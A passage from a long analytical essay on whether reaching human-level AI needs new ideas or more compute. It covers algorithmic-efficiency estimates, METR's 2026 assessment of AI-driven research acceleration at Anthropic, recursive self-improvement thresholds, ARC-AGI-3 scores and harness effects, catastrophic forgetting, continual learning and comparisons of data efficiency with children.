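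Children are a more serious problem for van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion. A child learns to behave like a person from a limited amount of experience, using about 10^24 operations if Cotra's estimate is right. The child doesn't learn from data alone, because evolution supplied a brain that was ready to learn, but a learning method may also have useful assumptions built in. If a computer can simulate a newborn's brain closely enough, and give it a body and company to learn from, the simulation is a feasible method for learning human-like behaviour.

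So if brains can be simulated, some feasible learner can acquire human-like behaviour. Engineers might still be unable to find such a learner. The theorem doesn't cover how much compute a search for learning methods would take, and evolution's 10^41 FLOP is the only figure that comes from a search known to have succeeded.

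## How much past progress came from compute and how much from ideas

Machine learning researchers have also been searching for better learning methods, using far less computation than evolution did. Their record gives some idea of how fast a deliberate search makes progress and whether that progress comes from new ideas or bigger computers.

### Measuring efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers estimate its growth by comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same level. If a 2020 model needed 10^22 FLOP and a 2022 model needed 10^21, efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

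Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted two standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose about 2.8 times a year. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. They concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had.

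Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. They estimated a gain of about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. An analysis from MIRI, also from December 2025, put the gain at 16 to 60 times a year for catching up with a capability that some model already had.

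These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Estimates based on text prediction miss most of the gains from reinforcement learning, while those based on benchmark scores include them. Repeating a result is also easier than achieving it first, because the developer knows it is possible and can train on a stronger model's outputs. Companies have published little about their training compute since 2024, so recent estimates rely partly on guesses about it.

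### Which ideas made the difference

Ho and colleagues' rate adds up to a gain of about 22,000-fold by 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from. They trained small transformers, replaced one modern component at a time with an older or simpler one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

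They tested five kinds of component: the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, the method of marking each token's position, normalisation (which keeps the network's internal values in a steady range), the schedule for changing the step size during training, and the optimiser, which turns gradients into updates. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Normalisation and the optimiser mattered most, while choosing between common step-size schedules made almost no difference.

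The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing an older design called the LSTM with transformers, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for changes they hadn't tested: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts networks (which use only part of the network for each token), about 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into tokens, and up to 3-fold for better data. That brought the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

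The researchers found most of the missing gain when they changed the scale. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and, unlike a transformer, keeps only a fixed-size summary of what it has read. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a better level it needed 29 times as much, and the researchers estimated the ratio at about 77 for the compute levels of 2017. The gap keeps growing because the LSTM's loss falls more slowly as compute increases.

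Extending these curves to the compute of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times:

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| From Kaplan and colleagues' balance of model size and data to a more even one | 3.7 times |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |

The first two sources account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Both depend on the amount of training compute, so a developer with a small budget would have gained much less. For models trained with 10^16 FLOP, the gain over ten years may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law gives over the same period.

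The small experiments are sound evidence that most individual tweaks achieve little, but the evidence for the figure of 352 is much weaker. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the fitted curves begin at about a millionth of the 2023 compute level. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data, which mattered more than architecture in the study that Patel helped fund.

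### Why there is no clean split

Suppose an old design has a reducible loss of $C^{-0.04}$ and a new one has $C^{-0.08}$, where $C$ is compute in units of one small test run. The exponents are invented and differ by more than is realistic.

| | 1 unit of compute | 10,000 units of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| New design | 1.00 | 0.48 |

A company starts with the old design and one unit of compute, and ends with the new design and 10,000 units, which lowers its loss by 0.52. If it buys the compute first, the loss falls by 0.31, and switching designs then lowers it by another 0.21. We would credit the idea with about 40% of the progress. If it switches designs first, the loss doesn't change, and buying the compute then lowers it by the full 0.52. In that case we would give the idea no credit, although the start and end points are the same in both cases.

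The measured gain in efficiency also depends on the level of performance. To reach a loss of 0.69, the old design needs 10,000 units and the new one needs 100, a 100-fold gain. To reach 0.48, the old design needs 100 million units and the new one needs 10,000, a 10,000-fold gain. If the company keeps the new design and increases its spending tenfold every year, its efficiency compared with the old design will appear to grow tenfold a year, even without any new ideas.

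Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with real designs. As mixture-of-experts transformers are trained with more compute, their efficiency relative to LSTMs seems to grow by 63% a year. They stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so there is no yearly growth by that comparison.

Reasoning models are a more recent case in which the effects of compute and ideas can't be separated. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability. Three were best described by a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. But in the same few months that models began writing out their reasoning, companies also increased reinforcement learning and let models use more compute to answer. Training a model to reason was a new idea, but it would have achieved little without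 the extra compute.

Past progress can't be divided into fixed shares for compute and ideas. Compute made the transformer valuable, but the same compute would have achieved much less without the transformer. This supports Sutton's claim that the best ideas are those that make use of more computation, but not the view that compute alone would have been enough.

### Whether ideas need compute too

Finding ideas also takes compute, because researchers have to test them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

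How much this limits progress depends on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. In a standard model, research effort is

$$R = \Big(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 E^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho},$$

where $L$ is the amount of research labour and $E$ is the compute available for experiments. Suppose both start at 1, and a company then gets ten times as much labour but no more compute. With $\sigma = 2$, research effort rises 4.3-fold, and still more labour would raise it without limit. With $\sigma = 0.5$ it rises only 1.8-fold, and no amount of labour could ever more than double it. The labour could come from machines, so a low value of $\sigma$ would be a serious problem for Patel's argument that automated researchers will find whatever is missing.

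Nobody has a reliable value for $\sigma$. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative price of labour and compute. They found that labour replaces compute quite easily if useful experiments can stay the same size, but hardly at all if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Both later worked with Cunningham on his paper, which calls their findings inconclusive and says it is still unclear which assumption is right.

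The transformer's history supports the second assumption for the most important ideas. An idea that gives a small gain in a small test may give a huge one at full scale, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some ideas could look harmful at small scale. Researchers would have to risk a large run to find out. However, the LSTM's disadvantage was already visible in models with under 30 million parameters, and it grew steadily enough to extrapolate. Researchers may be able to recognise a better design from how its loss falls across several small runs, without a large one.

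### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Studying a company that uses AI is a more direct way to find out whether machines can do research. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

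METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

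The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's own cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

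METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes it about two thirds faster. Employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, where those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, making each person faster at their own tasks wouldn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

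Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other developers go faster.

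The assessment is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but weaker evidence that it supplies the ideas. Employees told METR that the benefit came mainly from AI assistance rather than from research that AI did alone, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. That agrees with the tests of research judgement described earlier. For now, AI seems to be multiplying the labour that goes into testing people's ideas.

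METR also looked for shortages that might stop progress within 12 months, including a shortage of compute for experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant one. It changed its view several times during the work and isn't confident in this conclusion. The finding about training compute doesn't show how well labour can replace compute, because Anthropic could have increased its compute for experiments at the same time.

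### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Doubling the pace of progress once is different from a process that keeps speeding up. Better models help to improve algorithms, and better algorithms produce better models, but each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even without more people or compute. Their condition is

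$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times \varepsilon_{R,C}\times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first factor is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, $g_A$, divided by the growth rate of research effort, $g_R$. The second is how much effective research effort rises when models become more capable, and the third is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient.

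They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes the first factor 1. They set the third factor at 6.5, which means tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch index. The condition then holds if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. Reports from engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

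With these numbers the product is about 0.59. A 1% improvement in efficiency eventually leads to another 0.59%, then 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. The feedback more than doubles the original gain, but each round is smaller than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues add that the 9% seems to be rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

This result depends on how fast efficiency has been growing, which is the quantity researchers disagree about most. Changing only that assumption gives very different thresholds.

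| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 6 times | 9% |
| 10 times | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 2.5 to 10 times a year. At 6 times, the present feedback would almost exactly reach the threshold, and at 10 times it would already exceed it. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean each unit of research achieves less, which would raise the threshold again. In a note published by METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose".

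Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be temporary. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI learns to do one of them with almost no compute. Training as a whole then becomes about twice as efficient, and progress stops until somebody improves the other part. AI may get further with components whose improvements take little compute to test than with the basic design of the network. It may also get very good at improving algorithms without getting much better at other useful work, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration.

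Ramez Naam is more sceptical. He estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply only about 1.7 times. Naam expects AI to become superhuman in fields where results are easy to check and eventually to improve itself without human help, but he thinks diminishing returns will prevent runaway improvement unless somebody makes a major conceptual breakthrough.

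Naam's most telling evidence is OpenAI's record of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. On METR's coding tasks, by contrast, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder for models than benchmarks suggest.

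He admits that the tasks aren't the same, and the models came from different companies. The record is still a good reason to doubt that models will soon be able to run a whole research programme alone, which would require them to complete many such tasks in a row. It is a weaker reason to doubt the acceleration METR reported, because a model that needs help every 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time.

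We can't tell from the speed of progress alone whether the feedback has become strong enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infection leads to more than one other. In this model, a system can pass the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and it can progress very fast without passing the threshold. METR's finding that progress has doubled is compatible with a system on either side of the threshold.

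### What researchers expect

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The respondents chose to take part, so they weren't a random sample of AI researchers. Most were academics, and many had no access to what the leading companies were building.

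The answers also predate the mathematical proofs and the acceleration of 2026, which surprised even people who follow AI closely. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. The Forecasting Research Institute has a newer survey, from 2026, but it asked respondents when human-level AI would arrive rather than whether scaling would produce it, so we can't tell from it whether opinion on the AAAI question has changed.

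It is also unclear what the respondents were rejecting, because "scaling up current AI approaches" could mean only making the same models larger, or it could include the steady changes to data, design and training that have accompanied every increase in scale so far. Even someone who expects researchers or AI systems to find a missing idea and reach AGI within a few years could have answered "very unlikely".

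## What the strongest systems still lack

If today's methods lack a principle, there should be something that systems keep doing badly even as companies train better models. The main candidates are learning an unfamiliar task, keeping new skills, learning from little data, and acting in the physical world. Systems improved enormously at unfamiliar tasks during 2026, at least those that researchers know how to score.

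### From puzzles to games

Chollet's first ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, date from 2019. In each puzzle, a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. Making language models bigger hardly improved their scores. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters while it is being tested. Models that reason in writing, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3, then made further progress.

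ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take a person about 300 seconds instead of 30. The winners of that year's competition scored 24% with a small model trained partly on synthetic data. Leading commercial models improved too, but ARC Prize suspects that some of the improvement came from training on similar puzzles. A program can check the solutions, so a company could have a model invent millions of puzzles and train it on its own correct answers. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, its reasoning used the colour numbering from ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

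ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 games that come without instructions. *Schema* (2026) gives the split as 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for tests that ARC Prize runs itself, and 55 private ones for competitions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the basic score for the level is

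$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking costs nothing.

A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, carries out its moves and determines how much of its earlier moves it can still see. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists the launch scores, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives later scores.

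| System | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, best at launch in March 2026 | Standard | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | With OpenAI's own context management | 99.9% |

When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game was solved by at least one person, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Accounts of the human baseline also differ. The Decoder described it in March as the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize wrote in September that it used the median among players who finished the level. Astra at maximum effort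 used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than that median.

### What the two harnesses show

OpenAI had looked into the standard harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning retained and with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

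OpenAI ran that test itself, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect with Astra on the semi-private games. With the same two features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score on the standard harness. So Astra lost most of its points on the standard harness because it forgot between moves, not because it couldn't work out the rules.

The features contain no information about any particular game, so the 99.9% is very different from an earlier result by researchers at Duke University. Those researchers supplied the strategy themselves in a hand-built harness, with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game they knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

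Astra's higher score, 99.9%, is fairer for comparison with the human testers, because people also remember their reasoning between moves and would play badly if they didn't. The score from the standard harness, 62.7%, is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same interface. TNW admits that its launch coverage put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is still very large.

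Astra's reasoning and summaries help it through a game, but its parameters stay the same, so neither score shows that it can keep what it learns. The test was also expensive. If the 99.9% run covered all 55 semi-private games once, it cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

Models that run on a single graphics processor are far behind. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a score of 16.53 on hidden competition games, compared with 1.21 for the winner of the first milestone round. ARC Prize is due to announce the final competition results on 4 December 2026.

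Banwait thinks the main obstacle is perception. On the first level of one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro took 200 to 300 actions without finishing when it received the grid as numbers. It finished in 12 to 24 when it received a picture, and in 6 when it also had a description of the scene and could write code. These were single trials with one model, so the exact numbers mean little. Banwait's software reconstructed the grid perfectly in 23 games it hadn't been developed on, but its guesses from a single frame about what the objects did were right only 6% to 50% of the time, so the agent still had to test them by playing.

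### Why new training erases old skills

A person who learns one of these games can remember it a week later. Without stored notes, a language model would have to change its parameters to retain the game, and that can damage what it learned earlier. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting.

A model with two parameters shows how learning a new answer can break an old one. Suppose it computes $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ and has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, using $\theta_1=\theta_2=1$. Engineers then train it to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Because the second input is zero, changing $\theta_2$ can't affect this answer, so gradient descent only changes $\theta_1$, raising it to 3. The model now gets the new answer right, but when both inputs are 1 it answers 4 instead of 2.

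The model could have produced both answers with $\theta_1=3$ and $\theta_2=-1$. But the new objective did not include the old question, so nothing kept gradient descent from changing its answer. Mixing the old example into the new training would lead gradient descent to those values. This remedy is common, but engineers working on a language model have to keep enough old material to protect thousands of skills, and train on it again whenever they add something.

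Sutton's proposed solution draws on continual backprop, a method from his group in Alberta. It keeps resetting a few little-used artificial neurons so that the network always has some ready to learn. Networks trained for a long time can lose the ability to learn anything new, and the method directly addresses that problem. Preserving old knowledge is a separate problem, because a network could keep learning well while overwriting what it learned earlier.

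### Learning on the job

In a December 2025 essay, Patel gives an example of where continual learning would help. A biologist told an AI researcher that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. The researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel argues that nobody wants to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. A new employee would learn such tasks from a few corrections.

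Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, made a similar diagnosis in November 2026. According to CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol*, he wrote that models now have the intelligence to far surpass people in every field but lack knowledge of particular fields and ways of working. If he is right, most of what remains is learning on the job, and companies already have two ways to attempt it.

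One approach is to keep everything the model has seen in its context, which is its working memory. Models learn quickly this way, as Astra's games show, but it takes a lot of storage. In a June 2026 essay, Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an older open model, stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, or 320 gigabytes for a million tokens. The same model's parameters amount to only about 0.075 bits per token it read in training, some 35 million times less. Newer designs compress the context, and some people expect that six months of work will eventually fit in it.

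Patel doubts that written notes can make up for what these systems lack. He compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once, write down what went wrong, and hand the notes to another student who has never played.

The other way is to update the parameters. Sutton complains, in Sequoia Capital's interview, that a language model's parameters never change while people use it. There are exceptions, such as Cursor, a programming tool that updates its edit-suggestion model according to which suggestions people accept. But that model learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. Patel knows of no product that learns different things for different users this way. One person's sessions provide too little data.

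The method he finds most promising is on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, two copies of the model make predictions about the same text. The teacher can see the record of the session, $c$, and the student can't. Training makes the student's predictions match the teacher's. One way to write the objective, which should go down, is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

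The training is "on-policy" because the student writes the text $y$ itself. Suppose the session revealed that a firm's invoices need two signatures. If the student gives this a 10% chance and its teacher gives it 95%, the student will learn to expect two signatures without needing the record. It doesn't have to reproduce the whole week's conversation, and no program has to score its work.

Self-distillation gives feedback on every token, unlike a pass-or-fail score. Patel also expects it to make small, targeted changes, which should reduce forgetting. But the student can't learn anything the teacher missed, and it will copy the teacher's mistakes. The feedback also becomes less useful once the student has made an error, because the teacher would never have reached that point. Patel mentions a fix in which the teacher rewrites the rest of the attempt correctly.

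He offers no results from a model that has worked this way for months, so his case rests on the mechanism. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory dates from 2025. A good test of a newer method would have to check, weeks after the update, whether the model had kept the new skill without losing others. Existing methods may be closing the gap, but there isn't yet a series of scores, like the one for ARC-AGI-3, that would show it.

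### How much data a child gets

Continual learning is hard partly because models need so many examples to change their parameters usefully. LeCun often argues that people aren't as frugal with data as they seem, because a child takes in a great deal by looking. In one version of his comparison, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves have two million fibres that each carry about one byte a second:

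$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{6} \approx 1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}.$$

LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has seen about as much data as a language model gets from a large part of the public internet. The model's training text comes to about $9\times10^{13}$ bytes, or 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. LeCun concludes that text is too narrow a source for human-level intelligence. His estimate depends heavily on the data rate assumed for each optic nerve fibre. An earlier version assumed ten bytes a second and gave the child far more data than the model.

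The usual objection is that most of those bytes are redundant. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes, but a program could predict nearly all of them from the first second. If visual input can be compressed a thousandfold, an illustrative figure, the child's total falls to about $10^{11}$ bytes. English text compresses much less, perhaps elevenfold if we use the human figure of 0.7 bits per character, which leaves the model with about $8\times10^{12}$ bytes. By this count, the model has received roughly 70 times as much as the child.

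LeCun answers that redundancy is useful, because a learner can predict only what has structure. That's true, since nobody can learn anything from random noise, however many bytes it contains. But it means neither the raw total nor the compressed one measures how much there is to learn. Blind children also learn to speak and reason without any visual data, so sight can't be the main reason people learn these things from so little text.

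If we count words instead, the child looks far more efficient. A four-year-old who has heard 30 million words has heard about a millionth as much language as the model's 30 trillion tokens. Patel's June essay gives the same ratio for how efficiently models learn in training, as a point that optimists concede. The ratio exaggerates the child's advantage, because the model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages that a four-year-old doesn't.

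Optimists reply that training happens once and serves billions of sessions, so only efficiency within a session matters. The newest systems do well by that measure. Astra needed about half as many moves as people in small, unfamiliar games, but no comparable figure exists for a job that takes months to learn, where the learning has to last.

### Driving and robots

Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours, while companies with billions of hours of training data had still not achieved level-5 autonomous driving.

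El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) explains that level 5, the top of the car industry's scale, means driving without human intervention in all conditions, and that no car can do it. Some cars already reach level 4, which means driving without a human in limited areas or conditions. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, has carried paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel since 2020, in parts of a growing number of American cities. Another reader quoted by NDTV objected that such cars already drive better than people and that the label "level 5" is irrelevant. The label matters much less to a passenger, but it matters for LeCun's claim because a teenager who learns in one city can drive in another without a company preparing the way.

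Counting a 17-year-old's whole life as training, as the reply to LeCun does, gives about 100,000 hours at 16 waking hours a day. A billion hours of driving data is 10,000 times that, compared with 50 million times the 20 hours of driving lessons. The reply therefore removes most of LeCun's ratio but leaves a large gap. It also supports part of his view, since almost none of those 100,000 hours involved driving. The teenager can use what they learned from walking, cycling and watching other people, and a good world model is supposed to make that kind of transfer possible.

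LeCun added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. The same correction applies, since an eight-year-old has had eight years of practice at moving. Still, there is no general household robot service comparable to Waymo's. In December 2025 Patel argued that the fundamental problem was how well robots learn, rather than their hardware or a lack of data, because people need very little training to do useful work with existing robots by remote control. He thought robotics would be mostly solved if an equally good learner controlled the robots. Without one, companies have to collect examples of picking up dishes and folding laundry in a thousand homes.

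The remote-control argument is strong evidence that the machines are good enough for some useful work. It is weaker evidence of how much data a controller needs, because the human operator already has a lifetime of experience handling objects.

Robots might get their practice in simulation instead. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Google has released Genie 4, a model that generates three-dimensional worlds for robots to train in. Sutton and Javed's interviewer mentioned that newer driverless-car companies had trained their systems mostly in simulation and then adjusted them on real roads. Javed replied that engineers had to find and fix each mismatch between the simulator and the real world, which won't work for every task. He wants the agent to learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. How soon robots improve under existing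 methods will probably depend on whether generated worlds are accurate enough to avoid these repairs.

### Predictions that failed and predictions that held

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, even in games that machines could finish. Astra's results disproved this within six months. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as almost binary, because once a leading model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

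The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had also argued that, unlike people, models can reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and a program can check the answers. Astra's success in games designed to require almost no knowledge weakens the claim about knowledge, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games it was trained on.

Chollet and his colleagues' claim that pretraining alone wouldn't solve even the easy ARC-AGI-1 puzzles has held up better. In March 2026 the newest base models still did poorly on them. Astra's score of 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" doesn't refute the claim, because Astra isn't a base model and could still build on its earlier output as it played.

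Models also still make things up. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best result on one test of recall and hallucination, scoring 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). But TNW reports that the hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test fell from 92% for OpenAI's previous model to 51% for Astra. Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this rate is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

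Patel predicted in December 2025 that a company would probably release something it called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He also called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover the algorithm for AGI. By November 2026 he was arguing for something very close to the view he had called implausible. Progress in mathematics had changed his mind about what such a researcher could do, though no experiment had settled the question.

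People have also been too optimistic. Patel says that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work, but it couldn't. He had expected general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning to be enough, but each time a system acquired one of these, something else turned out to be missing.

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) acknowledged in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that it builds symbolic models of the games it plays, which he had long said AI would need. He says it is not yet known how robust this ability is, and he expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, a prediction that has not yet been settled.

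This record is a poor guide to how long any one gap will last. Benchmark designers choose tasks that current models fail, so a near-zero score at launch doesn't show that a task will stay hard. The gaps people discuss in any year are also the ones still open, which makes them look harder to close than gaps in general. But closing a gap has repeatedly failed to produce human-level intelligence, so closing the next one may not produce it either.

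Most of the limits that models overcame quickly involved tasks that fit into one session and give prompt feedback. There is reason to expect more trouble with lasting learning and general physical skill, because a model loses what it learns quickly when the session ends, and needs an enormous number of examples to learn anything that lasts. Self-distillation uses existing techniques to try to make this quick learning last. If it works across many jobs without erasing old skills, the case that continual learning needs a new principle will be much weaker.
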